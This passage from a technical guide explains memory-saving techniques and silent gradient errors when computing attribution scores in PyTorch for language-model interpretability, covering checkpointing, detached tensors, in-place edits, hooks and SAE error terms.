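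Transfers delay the backward pass less when the GPU computes something else in the meantime. *OOM* (2026), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only a few of a layer's many MLPs), counts only the time a transfer continues after the GPU's other work is done. A layer's 296 MiB takes about 12 milliseconds to return to the GPU. If the GPU still has 7 milliseconds of work on the layer above when the transfer starts, it waits about 5 milliseconds. This requires starting each transfer before the backward pass needs the tensor, but the hooks above start it only at that point.

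Checkpointing and offloading also work together. *OOM* keeps the checkpointed layer inputs in CPU memory, and can split a layer between attention and the experts and keep either half's tensors on the GPU. Keeping the experts' tensors there avoids running the experts again and repeating the exchange of tokens between GPUs. *LongStraw* (2026) checkpoints whole layers to train on contexts beyond two million tokens. Its backward pass goes from layer 77 to layer 0, and at each layer it brings stored data back from the CPU, recomputes the layer and releases the memory. Checkpointing only the attention blocks wasn't enough, because the experts' tensors stayed in memory.

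Pack hooks can also write to disk. The example in PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* writes each tensor with at least 1,000 numbers to a temporary file and returns an object that deletes the file when Python discards the object. The unpack hook must not delete the file, because PyTorch may call it several times.

These hooks have some limits:

- They apply only to the thread that sets them, so they have no effect inside `DataParallel`, PyTorch's older tool for several GPUs.
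- PyTorch raises an error if a program modifies a pack hook's input in place, but it doesn't detect the same change to an unpack hook's input.
- By default, they don't see the tensors that selective checkpointing keeps. Passing `respect_saved_tensors_hooks=True` to `checkpoint` changes this.

### Chaining the layers by hand

A program can also do without a graph of the whole model. It runs each layer separately and passes the gradient from one to the next as the vector in a vector-Jacobian product:

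```
with torch.no_grad():
    x, inputs = embed(tokens), []
    for layer in layers:
        inputs.append(x)
        x = layer(x)

x.requires_grad_(True)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(metric_from(x), x)

for layer, x in zip(reversed(layers), reversed(inputs)):
    x = x.detach().requires_grad_(True)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(layer(x), x, grad_outputs=g)
```

The function `metric_from` stands for the final normalization, the logits and the metric. After each step of the last loop, `g` is the gradient of the metric with respect to that layer's input. To score a neuron or head, a hook saves its activation while `layer(x)` runs, and the program adds that activation to the list of tensors passed to `autograd.grad`.

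The computation is the same as with one checkpoint per layer, but the recomputation is now explicit in the code, so the programmer can see which hooks are active in each loop. A patch has to be active in both loops.

Working by hand also removes the need for the large caches. If the program stores the layer inputs of the clean run too, it can rerun both versions of a layer, subtract, multiply by the gradient, and discard everything before moving on. The example then needs 1 GiB for the two sets of inputs and about 0.5 GiB for the current layer on top of the weights, for a peak of about 16.5 GiB.

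The weights can also stay in CPU memory, because only one layer runs at a time and each layer's weights take only 416 MiB. The example then fits in about 2 GiB of GPU memory. The program moves 15 GiB of weights to the GPU once for the forward loop and once for the backward loop, which takes about 0.65 seconds each time at 25 GB per second. These transfers are acceptable for a few prompts but slow for thousands.

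### Smaller batches and more GPUs

Reducing the batch size saves memory, and the only drawback is a slower computation. In the example, integrated gradients with ten interpolation steps in one batch would need 92.5 GiB of saved tensors, while looping over the steps one at a time needs 9.25 GiB.

A batch can't be smaller than one example. *dattri-LLM* (2026) measures memory at that size to isolate what the model and the attribution method need. The library scores training examples instead of activations, so it needs parameter gradients. For two methods that also estimate curvature, it used 14.2% as much memory on a 3-billion-parameter model as a competing library, *Bergson* (2026). The method's own storage can therefore affect memory use more than the batch size does.

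The simplest way to use several GPUs is to put a block of consecutive layers on each one. Each GPU then holds its own layers' weights and saved tensors. PyTorch records the copy of the residual stream from one GPU to the next, so a single backward pass runs through all of them. The program needs almost no changes, but one prompt doesn't run faster because the GPUs run one after another.

Extra GPUs are better than checkpointing for attribution graphs with many targets, because checkpointing would recompute the layers for every batch of backward passes. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced graphs of neurons in models up to Qwen3 32B, whose weights alone take about 60 GiB in 16-bit precision.

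Several GPUs can also share a single layer. In fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU keeps a slice of every weight matrix and gathers the full matrix when the layer runs. *Bergson* uses FSDP on two to eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each to collect gradients from a 12-billion-parameter model.

### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

In 2026, the largest open models that researchers ran backward passes through were in work on the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic. For each layer, the lens is a matrix of the average effect that small changes in that layer's residual stream have on the final layer's residual stream. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the width of the stream. Attribution for a single metric needs only one backward pass, so hardware that can fit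 a lens can also run attribution on similarly short prompts.

*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a lens for Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights would take 1.9 TB, more than the roughly 1.1 TB of memory on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The fit used the official 4-bit version of the weights, which takes a little over 0.5 TB. The program expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and multiplies by them in a single operation, so the expanded matrices don't stay in memory. This works because the weights are frozen, so no step needs a gradient for the 4-bit numbers.

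The fit used 250 prompts of at most 128 tokens. It computed 64 of the stream's 6,144 dimensions at a time, so each prompt needed 96 backward passes and took about 526 seconds on one eight-GPU machine. With the prompts split across two machines, the fit took 18.6 hours.

Fireworks AI fitted a lens for Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 on 14 short passages. One passage took 7,168 backward evaluations and about 5.25 hours on a machine with eight B300 GPUs, and the whole fit took 592 GPU-hours. At about 2.6 seconds per evaluation, a single attribution would take seconds.

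Modified backward passes run at this scale too. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides two lenses for a mixture-of-experts model with about 280 billion parameters, one computed with standard gradients and one with rules like RelP's. The modified backward pass treats the router, which chooses the experts for each token, as constant. The weights use 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and the prompts again have at most 128 tokens.

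All these runs used short prompts, so the weights were the main obstacle. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the stored activations would be the main obstacle instead, and checkpointing or offloading would matter more than the weight format.

### An order to try

The memory peaks below are for attribution patching on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 tokens. The starting peak, with unfrozen parameters, is about 37 GiB, and each peak includes the savings from the steps above it.

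1. Freeze the parameters before the forward pass (30 GiB).
2. Compute logits only at the last position (29 GiB).
3. Cache only the activations to be scored, and keep differences instead of both copies (26.5 GiB).
4. Start the graph at the earliest layer and the first token that matter. The saving depends on the question, and is zero if every layer and position counts.
5. Run one prompt, one interpolation step or one target at a time.
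6. Checkpoint every layer with `use_reentrant=False`, and leave patching hooks in place until the backward pass ends (18 GiB).
7. Spread the layers over several GPUs. Do this before step 6 if the same graph serves many backward passes.
8. Chain the layers by hand (16.5 GiB), and keep the weights in CPU memory if necessary (2 GiB).
9. Move saved tensors to the CPU or to disk if recomputing them is slower than transferring them, or if a layer's own saved tensors don't fit.
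10. Use weights with fewer bits. This comes last because it changes the activations, so the scores describe the compressed model.

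## How does a detached tensor spoil a gradient silently?

Several of the memory savings above leave part of the computation out of the autograd graph on purpose. When code does this by accident, the gradients are wrong and PyTorch often raises no error. In the earlier example, m = b·c with b = a² and c = 3a, one extra call is enough:

```
a = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
b, c = a ** 2, 3 * a
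m = b * c.detach()            # 24, the same metric as before
torch.autograd.grad(m, a)     # 24, should be 36
```

The backward pass still sends 24 to a through b, but the 12 that should arrive through c is missing. The result is the exact gradient of a different function, in which c is fixed at 6. Torchviz can draw the graph, which makes a missing branch visible. *pytorch detach* uses it on x² + x³, whose gradient at x = 1 falls from 5 to 2 when x³ is computed from a detached x.

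### Full cuts and partial cuts

A full cut removes every path from an activation to the metric, and PyTorch usually reports it in one of three ways:

- If the metric has no history, `.backward()` raises an error.
- If the metric has a history but the activation isn't part of it, `autograd.grad` raises an error saying that the tensor appears not to have been used in the graph. After `.backward()`, the activation's `.grad` is simply `None`.
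- If the activation lacks the `requires_grad` flag, `autograd.grad` raises a different error. Setting `allow_unused=True` doesn't suppress this one, as a user found in *Even with setting `allow_unused = True` in `torch.autograd.grad()`, I get an error*.

A partial cut leaves the gradient at least one path, so the backward pass succeeds. The accidentally detached attention output in the first section is a partial cut because the residual stream carries the gradient around the block. If this happens in layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John prompt, the gradients in layers 10 and 11 are still correct. The heads in layers 7 and 8 matter partly because they change where heads in layer 9 attend, and their scores now omit that effect. They still get nonzero scores from paths through layer 10, so the output looks normal.

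Checking `requires_grad` on each block's own output after the forward pass detects a detached attention output, which lacks the flag even though the residual stream still has it. The check doesn't detect a cut inside a block, such as a detached query, because the output still gets the flag through the values.

### Hooks that cache activations

The *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), shows a typical caching hook. SAEs are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The hook stores `hidden_states.detach()`, and the model runs under `torch.no_grad()`. Both are right for the guide's purpose, which is to see which features are active. In an attribution script, however, the stored tensor has no gradient. Calling `requires_grad_(True)` on it only replaces one error with another, because the model never used the detached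 tensor.

A hook that returns the detached tensor does more damage, because PyTorch uses a hook's return value in place of the module's output:

```
def hook(module, args, out):
    cache[name] = out.detach()
    return cache[name]          # cuts the graph here
```

The fix is to store `out` itself in the run that needs gradients, and to return nothing. Detached copies are suitable only for the other run, whose activations serve as constants. The equivalent in NNsight, another library for reading and changing activations, is to take the live activation during the forward pass and then read its `.grad` inside the backward context, as nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* recommends. Asking for the activation after the logits raises an error.

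The previous section correctly started the graph at layer 16 by detaching that layer's input and setting its `requires_grad` flag. If a hook does this to every attention output, though, each output becomes a fresh leaf, the paths between them disappear, and only the last output's gradient is still correct. For example, let p be an early output, q = 3(x + p) a later one, and m = x + p + q. The gradient of m with respect to p should be 4, of which 3 comes through q. If q is a fresh leaf, the computed gradient is 1.

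### Values that leave the graph

Some conversions copy or share a tensor's numbers without its history. They often occur in code that computes the metric or edits an activation.

| Code | What happens | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| `x.data` | Same values, no history, no warning | Use `x`, or `x.detach()` for a deliberate cut |
| `x.numpy()` | An error if PyTorch tracks `x`; the message recommends `x.detach().numpy()`, which makes the cut | Do the calculation in PyTorch |
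| `torch.tensor(x)` | A new leaf with copied values, and a warning | Use `x` or `x.clone()` |
| `torch.tensor([x1, x2])` | A new leaf built from plain numbers | `torch.stack([x1, x2])` |
| `x.item()`, `float(x)` | A Python number | Keep the tensor until after the backward pass |

Of these, `.data` is the worst choice, even when you mean to cut the graph. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.Tensor.detach*, a detached tensor shares memory with the original, and overwriting either one may trigger an error in PyTorch's correctness checks. Those checks don't cover changes made through `.data`.

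If the conversion detaches the whole metric, `.backward()` raises an error. A common repair, `torch.tensor(metric.item(), requires_grad=True)`, hides the mistake by making the metric a new leaf that requires a gradient. The backward pass then starts and ends at this leaf, so every activation's `.grad` stays `None`.

### Code that runs without recording

In PyTorch, tensors computed under `torch.no_grad()` can be used in later recorded computations, where they act as constants. If only one block of the model runs this way, the gradient omits only the paths through that block, and PyTorch raises no error.

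PyTorch prohibits using tensors created in *inference_mode* in computations that autograd records, but it raises an error only when a recorded operation has to save such a tensor for the backward pass. Multiplying one by a tracked tensor therefore fails. Addition saves neither tensor, so an attention output computed in inference mode can be added to the residual stream without an error.

Both modes also work as function decorators, in which case the calling code doesn't show that recording is off. For example, the `generate()` method in Hugging Face's Transformers library has a no-grad decorator. Wrapping the call in `torch.enable_grad()` doesn't help, because the decorator turns recording off again inside it. The fix is to take only the tokens from `generate()` and run the model on the whole sequence in an ordinary forward pass.

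Forward mode, the alternative way of computing derivatives, can expose a cut made by `no_grad` but not one made by `detach()`. `detach()` removes forward-mode derivatives too, so both modes give 24 in the example. `no_grad` leaves them in place, so if c = 3a runs under `no_grad`, the backward pass gives 24 and forward mode gives 36.

**A prefix without gradients.** Turning off gradients for the nine tokens that both prompts share, as in the previous section, is safe for attribution patching. The gradients at later positions stay exact, since no later activation can affect an earlier one. But with a baseline of zero, as in RelP on a single prompt, the shared tokens have nonzero scores too. One of them is the first "Mary", the name that the model has to copy. The error shows up as missing or zero scores at all the early positions, and recording the whole prompt fixes it.

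`model.eval()` only changes how certain modules compute their output. Dropout stops setting random activations to zero, and batch normalization uses stored statistics. PyTorch still records the graph, so a script that relies on `eval()` to turn gradients off for the clean run keeps that run's saved tensors in memory.

A researcher with missing gradients might call `model.train()` to get them back. This doesn't restore them, but it does turn on dropout, which makes the attribution scores wrong. By default, GPT-2 drops a new random 10% of activations in each run, so the clean and corrupted runs differ even at the nine shared positions. Nonzero attribution patching scores at those positions are a sign of this mistake. Neither `no_grad` nor inference mode switches the model to evaluation mode, so attribution code should always call `eval()` separately. Hugging Face's built-in gradient checkpointing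 works only in training mode, so anyone using it with GPT-2 should first set the dropout rates to zero.

### Choices that have no derivative

Some operations select among options and return integers, which have no useful derivative. For example, `torch.topk` returns the largest values, which carry gradients, and their indices, which don't.

Suppose a router in a mixture-of-experts model gives two experts scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and sends the token to the higher-scoring one. The experts' outputs are 5 and 1. The gradient with respect to the second score is zero, which is correct for a tiny change. But a patch that raises that score by 0.2 switches the expert, and the output falls from 5 to 1. Real routers usually multiply each chosen expert's output by a weight computed from the scores, so some gradient reaches the scores, but it still doesn't account for a switch between experts.

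No autograd setting corrects this, but a program can save the chosen indices in the clean and corrupted runs and compare them. Where they differ, the estimate needs a real patch. The same applies to SAEs that keep only the k largest features.

Text generation contains the same kind of step. Each token the model chooses is an integer, so a metric on the twentieth answer token has a gradient through attention to the prompt but none through the choice of the first nineteen tokens. The scores correctly measure what drives the twentieth token given the text so far, but they are wrong as a measure of what in the prompt led the model to this answer.

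### When `None` becomes zero

PyTorch returns a gradient of `None` when it finds no path to a tensor, and zero when a path exists but the derivative is zero. Code that replaces `None` with zero therefore makes a detached component look unimportant. The error is hard to notice because most heads have almost no effect anyway, as Jantsch and colleagues found.

In `autograd.grad`, `materialize_grads=True` returns zeros instead of `None` for unused tensors. It also turns off the error for them, because `allow_unused` defaults to the value of `materialize_grads`.

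In *Gradient of loss (that depends on gradient of network)*, a user set `allow_unused=True`, and a later function that joins gradients into one vector crashed on a `None`. The user switched to `materialize_grads`, which replaces `None` with zeros. That suited the user's calculation of a standard deviation over all the gradients, but in an attribution script it would have removed the last warning that a tensor was detached.

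Other code can hide missing gradients just as silently, such as `grads.get(name, 0)`, a loop that skips every `None`, or a tensor of zeros into which hooks write their scores. If the gradient never reaches an activation, its hook never runs and its score stays zero. Initializing the tensor to NaN ("not a number") instead keeps missing scores visible.

Some `None` results are correct. PyTorch builds a new graph for each input, so in a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that no token used has no gradient on that prompt. *Autograd.grad get None for some variable occassionally* describes getting `None` for the same few layers, but only on some inputs. A script can list the components that may lack a gradient and raise an error if any other component returns `None`.

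One frequent cause has nothing to do with `detach()`. In *Torch.autograd.grad and tensor slicing*, a user asked for the gradient of a slice of x, but the calculation had used x itself. The slice is a new tensor on a side branch, with no path to the result. Researchers make this mistake when they want one head or one position:

```
torch.autograd.grad(metric, acts[:, -1])       # error: not used
torch.autograd.grad(metric, acts)[0][:, -1]    # correct
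```

### A patch should be constant

A patched-in activation comes from another run, so it shouldn't carry gradients back into that run. If the clean activations keep their computation history, the backward pass continues through the patch into the clean run. Any tensor that both runs use, such as a zero tensor that the program adds in each, then gets the sum of two gradients. Running the clean prompt under `no_grad` prevents this.

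The constant also blocks the gradient to everything before it, which is correct for the patched model. Suppose an activation y is 2, the metric is y², and a hook replaces y with 5. The metric is 25 whatever the earlier layers do, so their gradient through y is zero. If the hook instead adds 3 to y, as researchers do when they steer a model with a fixed vector, the metric is again 25, but its gradient with respect to y is 10. This is also correct, because raising y by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.10.

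If a researcher patches a head in layer 9 and uses the same run to score the heads before it, the scores exclude every effect through the patched head. They measure only what else matters while that head stays fixed. Measuring total effects requires gradients from an unpatched run. For the same reason, integrated gradients on activations has to interpolate one layer at a time.

### The error term of a spliced autoencoder

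To score SAE features, a researcher can insert the autoencoder into the model so that the features become part of the computation graph. The autoencoder turns an activation x into feature activations f and rebuilds x from them as x̂, the sum of each feature's activation times that feature's fixed vector. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the program adds the error ε = x − x̂ to x̂, and the later layers receive exactly x.

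The error is too large to leave out. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in x. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing the residual stream's error terms from a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B destroyed the model's performance.

The gradients depend on how the program computes ε. Take x = 5 and a single feature f = 0.8x = 4 whose vector is the number 1. Then x̂ = 4 and ε = 1. If the metric is the square of the value the later layers receive, the correct gradient is 10 for both x and f.

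| Treatment of the error | Gradient for f | Gradient for x |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subtraction, x − x̂ | 0 | 10 |
| Constant | 10 | 8 |
| Constant, with a pass-through gradient | 10 | 10 |

With ordinary subtraction, x̂ enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so every feature's gradient is exactly zero. Marks and colleagues fix this with a stop-gradient on the error. The gradient for x then has to pass through the autoencoder, which rebuilds only 80% of x in the example, so the scores of all earlier components are wrong. Five such autoencoders in a row would shrink the gradient to about a third. Marks and colleagues correct this with a pass-through gradient, which replaces the gradient at x with the gradient from just after the autoencoder.

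One version of SAELens computes the error under `no_grad`, which gives the middle row of the table. It reconstructs x a second time, with no interventions, to get the error. A comment in the code explains why `x - x_hat.detach()` won't do. If a researcher sets f to 0, x̂ falls to 0, the error rises to 5, and their sum is still 5, so removing a feature would have no effect. The following code avoids that problem and gives the values in the last row:

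```
with torch.no_grad():
    recon = sae.decode(sae.encode(x))    # no interventions here
f = sae.encode(x.detach()).requires_grad_(True)
x_down = sae.decode(f) + (x - recon)
```

For feature scores alone, it's simpler not to insert the autoencoder. By the chain rule, a feature's gradient is the dot product of the gradient at x with the feature's vector, and the error's gradient is the gradient at x. This takes one backward pass through the unmodified model, so there is no splice to get wrong. Marks and colleagues describe this method but don't use it.

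To measure connections between features, the encoder has to read the live x. An earlier feature affects f through the encoder, and the `x.detach()` in the code above removes that effect from the gradient. When the target of a connection is an error term, which has as many numbers as the stream, the direct approach takes one backward pass per number. Marks and colleagues need only two passes. They compute the metric's gradient g with respect to the error, then differentiate the dot product of g and the error while treating g as a constant.

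With d = 3u, a metric of d² and u = 1, g is 6 and the correct result is 6 × 3 = 18. If the first call used `create_graph=True` and g is not detached, g keeps its own history, so the second pass differentiates g too and returns 36.

For direct effects, it is correct to treat the reconstruction error as a constant, with no pass-through. *DifFRACT* does this and blocks the gradient at its transcoders' outputs. Each error still gets a score for its effect on a later feature, but earlier features get no credit for producing the error.

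## What do in-place operations and hooks do to gradients?

An in-place operation overwrites a tensor's memory instead of making a new one. Attribution code does this often, for example when it switches off attention head 3 with `z[:, :, 3, :] = 0`. PyTorch usually still computes the right gradient. Mistakes tend to come from other code that shares the overwritten memory, such as a cache, or from hooks that belong to an earlier version of the tensor.

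### How PyTorch records an overwrite

ezyang (2026), in *Autograd and Mutation*, gives a simple rule: the autograd graph always describes an equivalent program that overwrites nothing. Take this code:

```
y = x ** 2
y.mul_(2)          # doubles y in place
```

If `y = x ** 2`, PyTorch treats the in-place edit `y *= 2` as `y2 = y * 2`, with every later use of `y` referring to `y2`. It adds a node for the multiplication and points `y.grad_fn` to it. The edit overwrites the squared values, but the square's node remains in the graph.

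In-place operations are harder to track on a view, which is a tensor that shares memory with another tensor, called its base. Slicing, transposing and most reshaping produce views, so `z[:, :, 3, :]` is a view of the tensor that holds all the heads' outputs. Suppose x = (1, 3) and y = x² = (1, 9). Doubling the view `y[0]` in place changes y to (2, 9), so PyTorch must also update y's history. It gives y a node called `CopySlices`, which applies the multiplication's derivative to the edited part and passes the rest of the gradient through. The gradient of `y.sum()` with respect to x is then (4, 6), which is correct. If y has other views, PyTorch updates their history only when the program next uses them.

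`z[:, :, 3, :].zero_()` switches off head 3, but `z[:, :, [3], :].zero_()` leaves the model unchanged and raises no error, because indexing with a list makes a copy instead of a view. Assigning with `=` works in both cases.

JAX avoids the whole problem because its arrays can't change. The expression `z.at[:, :, 3].set(0)` returns a new array.

### Version counters

The backward pass uses tensors saved during the forward pass, and an in-place operation can overwrite them. PyTorch detects this with a version counter on each tensor, which goes up by one at every in-place operation. A view shares its base's counter, and a detached tensor shares the original's. When an operation saves a tensor, it also records the counter's value. If the counter has changed by the time the backward pass uses the tensor, PyTorch raises an error.

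Whether an in-place edit works therefore depends on what the neighbouring operations saved for the backward pass. A softmax saves its output, so zeroing an attention weight in place right after the softmax causes an error in the backward pass. The matrix multiplication that produces a head's output saves its inputs but not its output, so a hook can safely overwrite that output.

PyTorch's in-place correctness check covers whole tensors. In the forum thread *Disable in-place correctness version check / any other workaround*, a user overwrote only parts of a tensor that didn't affect the gradient, and PyTorch still raised an error. A reply called this an annoying limit of the detection. The context manager `allow_mutation_on_saved_tensors` can avoid the error by copying a saved tensor just before an edit would overwrite it. PyTorch requires both the forward and the backward pass to run inside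 it.

Because of these checks, the PyTorch documentation states that if in-place code raises no error, "you can be sure that the computed gradients are correct." This guarantee was still there as of the June 2026 update. The documentation also discourages in-place operations in most cases, because they rarely save much memory.

### Where the promise stops

The promise covers only edits that PyTorch can see and record. Writing through `.data` changes the memory without changing the counter. Here a script steers a sigmoid's output by adding 1 to it:

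```
x = torch.tensor(0., requires_grad=True)
p = torch.sigmoid(x)          # 0.5
p.data.add_(1)                # 1.5
torch.autograd.grad(p, x)     # -0.75, should be 0.25
```

Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the gradient should still be 0.25. But PyTorch computes the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p), from the overwritten value and gets 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, which has the wrong sign and three times the correct magnitude. Both `p.detach().add_(1)` and `p.add_(1)` make the backward pass raise an error, while `p = p + 1` gives 0.25. The *0.4.0 Migration Guide* (PyTorch, 2018) shows the same contrast between a wrong gradient and an error by zeroing a sigmoid's output.

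A second gap opens when the edit runs under `torch.no_grad()`. The counter goes up, but PyTorch doesn't record the operation. In this example, z stands for the outputs of two heads, and the first head is switched off:

```
x = torch.tensor([3., 4.], requires_grad=True)
z = 2 * x                     # 6 and 8
with torch.no_grad():
    z[0] = 0
m = 5 * z[0] + z[1]           # 8
torch.autograd.grad(m, x)     # (10, 2), should be (0, 2)
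```

The metric no longer depends on the first input, yet its gradient with respect to that input is 10. The check raises no error because no operation had saved z. The backward pass acts as if the edit had added a constant of −6. That would be right for steering with a fixed vector, but an ablation cuts the connection, so the gradient should be zero. Moving the edit out of the `no_grad` block fixes the gradient.

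Code outside PyTorch, such as a custom GPU kernel, can also write to a tensor's memory. It has to call `torch.autograd.graph.increment_version` afterwards, or the checks won't detect the change. A NumPy array made with `x.detach().numpy()` shares the tensor's memory too, so writing to the array changes the tensor without updating the counter.

### The overwritten cache

The promise also says nothing about tensors that the researcher's own code stored. The usual caching hook keeps `out.detach()`, which shares memory with the original. If a later hook edits the activation in place, the cache changes with it:

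```
x = torch.tensor([3., 4.], requires_grad=True)
z = 2 * x                     # 6 and 8
cache = {"z": z.detach()}
z[0] = 0                      # ablate the first head
m = 5 * z[0] + z[1]           # 8
torch.autograd.grad(m, x)     # (0, 2), correct
cache["z"]                    # (0, 8), should be (6, 8)
```

The gradient is correct, and PyTorch raises no error because the backward pass doesn't use the old value. But suppose a script later uses this cache as the clean activations for attribution patching, and the same head outputs 1 with a gradient of 5 in the corrupted run. The head's score should be (6 − 1) × 5 = 25, but the overwritten cache gives (0 − 1) × 5 = −5. A head that supports the right answer then appears to oppose it.

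Storing `z.detach().clone()` or ablating a copy prevents this. If the model runs on a GPU, moving the cached tensor to the CPU also prevents it, because the transfer makes a copy. A script that works with its cache on the CPU can therefore give wrong results after someone moves the cache to the GPU to save time.

Storing `z` itself, without `detach()`, has the same problem, and it also makes autograd return the gradient with respect to the edited activation instead of the original. After the edit, `autograd.grad(m, cache["z"])` returns (5, 1), but the correct gradient for the first head's original output is 0, because the ablation discarded that output.

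### Which version a tensor hook belongs to

A tensor hook stays attached to the version of the tensor on which the program registered it. PyTorch binds the hook to the tensor's current `grad_fn`, and an in-place edit gives the tensor a new one. PyTorch illustrates this with a sine followed by an in-place cosine. With a starting value of 1 and a hook on each side of the edit, the example becomes:

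```
x = torch.tensor(1., requires_grad=True)
t = x.sin()                   # 0.841
t.register_hook(before)
t.cos_()                      # 0.666
t.register_hook(after)
t.backward()
```

The metric here is the final t, so `after` receives a gradient of 1. The other hook, `before`, receives the gradient with respect to the old value of t, which was 0.841. That gradient is the derivative of the cosine at 0.841, −sin(0.841) = −0.746. Both gradients are correct for their respective values of t.

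In attribution, the difference can make an important head look irrelevant. If a script registers a gradient hook on the two heads' outputs and then ablates the first head in place, the hook receives (0, 1), where the zero means only that the script discarded the first head's output. If it registers the hook after the ablation, the hook receives (5, 1).

`retain_grad()` works differently. PyTorch's *Fix retains grad behavior after in-place (#79996)* ties the request to keep a gradient to the tensor, so the request moves to the newest `grad_fn` after each in-place edit. In the example, `t.grad` is 1 whether `retain_grad()` is called before or after the cosine. To get the earlier version's gradient without a hook, a program can call `torch.autograd.graph.get_gradient_edge(t)` before the edit and pass the result to `autograd.grad` instead of the tensor.

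In older versions of PyTorch, if a program registered a hook, edited the tensor in place and registered a second hook, PyTorch attached both hooks to the old `grad_fn` without raising an error. In the example, both hooks would have received −0.746. The change that corrected `retain_grad()` fixed this for C++ hooks but deferred the fix for Python hooks, which PyTorch's *Improve hooks ordering behavior (#85849)* still listed as wrong. PyTorch's *Recent autograd hooks improvements* then announced that the sequence "no longer produces silently incorrect results". Anyone rerunning old attribution code in its original environment can use the six lines above to check for the bug.

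### Hooks that change gradients

Hooks on the same tensor run in the order they were registered, and each receives the gradient as the previous hook left it. If one hook halves the gradient, a recording hook registered after it stores the halved values. `.grad` on a tensor with `retain_grad()` always holds the final result, because PyTorch fills it after all the tensor's hooks have run.

A hook can replace a gradient by returning a new tensor, but it should not modify its argument, according to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.Tensor.register_hook*. In the residual stream update `x_mid = x + attention(x)`, the backward pass sends the same gradient to both terms, and PyTorch can use one tensor for both. A hook that blocks the attention output with `g.zero_()` may therefore also erase the gradient flowing directly to `x`, which would give every earlier activation a score of zero. Returning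 `torch.zeros_like(g)` blocks only the attention output. GradDrop needs this kind of hook, so the in-place error would affect all of its backward passes.

### Module backward hooks

PyTorch can also attach a backward hook to a whole module, with `register_full_backward_hook`. The hook receives the gradients with respect to the module's inputs and outputs. A module can have several of each, with separate histories, so PyTorch needs a single place in the graph where all the gradients arrive together. PyTorch's developer notes on module hooks describe how it makes one:

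1. Before the module runs, PyTorch passes all its input tensors through a dummy function that returns them unchanged. This creates one node for all the inputs.
2. After the module runs, it does the same with the outputs.
3. In the backward pass, the output node stores the gradients it receives. When the input node's gradients are ready, PyTorch calls the user's hook with both sets.

An older method, `register_backward_hook`, skips the dummy functions and attaches the hook to the node that produced the module's first output. It gives correct gradients only if the module consists of one operation. For a module that computes (3x)² at x = 1, the last operation is the square, so the hook gives an input gradient of 2 × 3 = 6, while the true gradient with respect to x is 18. PyTorch has deprecated the method, but older attribution code still contains it.

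The new method also ignores inputs that the caller passes by keyword. Hugging Face's Llama code passes hidden states to the attention block this way, so reading the output gradient is safer. `torch.autograd.grad` runs only the nodes it needs, so if a script asks for the gradient of an activation inside a module, the backward pass may stop before the module's input node, and the module's hook then never runs. Tensor hooks don't have this problem, since PyTorch runs them whenever it computes their tensor's gradient.

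In-place edits cause problems because the dummy functions return views. An in-place edit to a view normally makes PyTorch rebuild the view's history on top of its base, which here would bypass the dummy function's node and the hook attached to it. PyTorch 1.8.1 only warned that the gradients would be incorrect. In the forum thread *Getting this warning; Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view*, a user reported this warning with DenseNet-121, an image classifier whose ReLU functions overwrite their input to save memory. By version 1.10, the same situation raised an error, as another user reported in *Get RuntimeError when using `register_full_backward_hook`*.

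The solution in the first thread was to turn off the in-place option of the activation functions. One participant tried to do so with a loop containing `layer = nn.ReLU(inplace=False)`, which had no effect because it only gives a new value to the loop's own variable. Changing the existing module works:

```
for module in model.modules():
    if isinstance(module, torch.nn.ReLU):
        module.inplace = False
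```

The loop doesn't reach in-place calls written directly in a model's forward function, which the programmer has to edit by hand.

### Editing in place in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a library for running language models with a named hook point at each important activation. A hook point is a module that returns its input unchanged, so that users can attach hooks to it. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* calls editing the tensor in place and returning it "the common pattern", and its example of ablating a head does this:

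```
def ablate(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z
```

For a forward pass with no cache and no gradients, the pattern is fine, and it avoids a copy. In attribution code its result depends on what else uses the tensor:

| What else uses the tensor | Result of the in-place edit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct |
| A cache that stored it without a copy | The cache changes, with no error |
| A tensor hook from before the edit | The hook gets the gradient for the old value |
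| The operation that produced it, as a saved tensor | An error in the backward pass |
| A backward hook at the same hook point | An error in the forward pass |

The cache problem can also affect a hook point that the researcher never edited. The residual stream after layer 5 is also the stream before layer 6, and because hook points return their input unchanged, both hook points can refer to the same memory. An in-place edit to the stream before layer 6 then changes the cached value for the stream after layer 5.

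An in-place edit takes effect even if the hook function returns nothing. The guide's statement that returning `None` leaves the activation unchanged holds only if the function hasn't already overwritten it. For example, a hook that centres the activations with `z -= z.mean()` before storing them changes the model's output, even if it was meant only to read them.

One extra line protects the cache and prevents both errors:

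```
def ablate(z, hook):
    z = z.clone()
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z
```

PyTorch records the copy, so the gradient still flows to the other heads. A tensor hook on the original `z` gets the gradient for the value before the edit, which is zero for head 3. To get the gradient for the edited value, a script has to register the hook on the copy. On Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 tokens, a copy of one layer's head outputs takes 16 MiB, while the backward pass needs gigabytes, so copying is the better default whenever a script computes gradients.

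### Gradient hooks in TransformerLens

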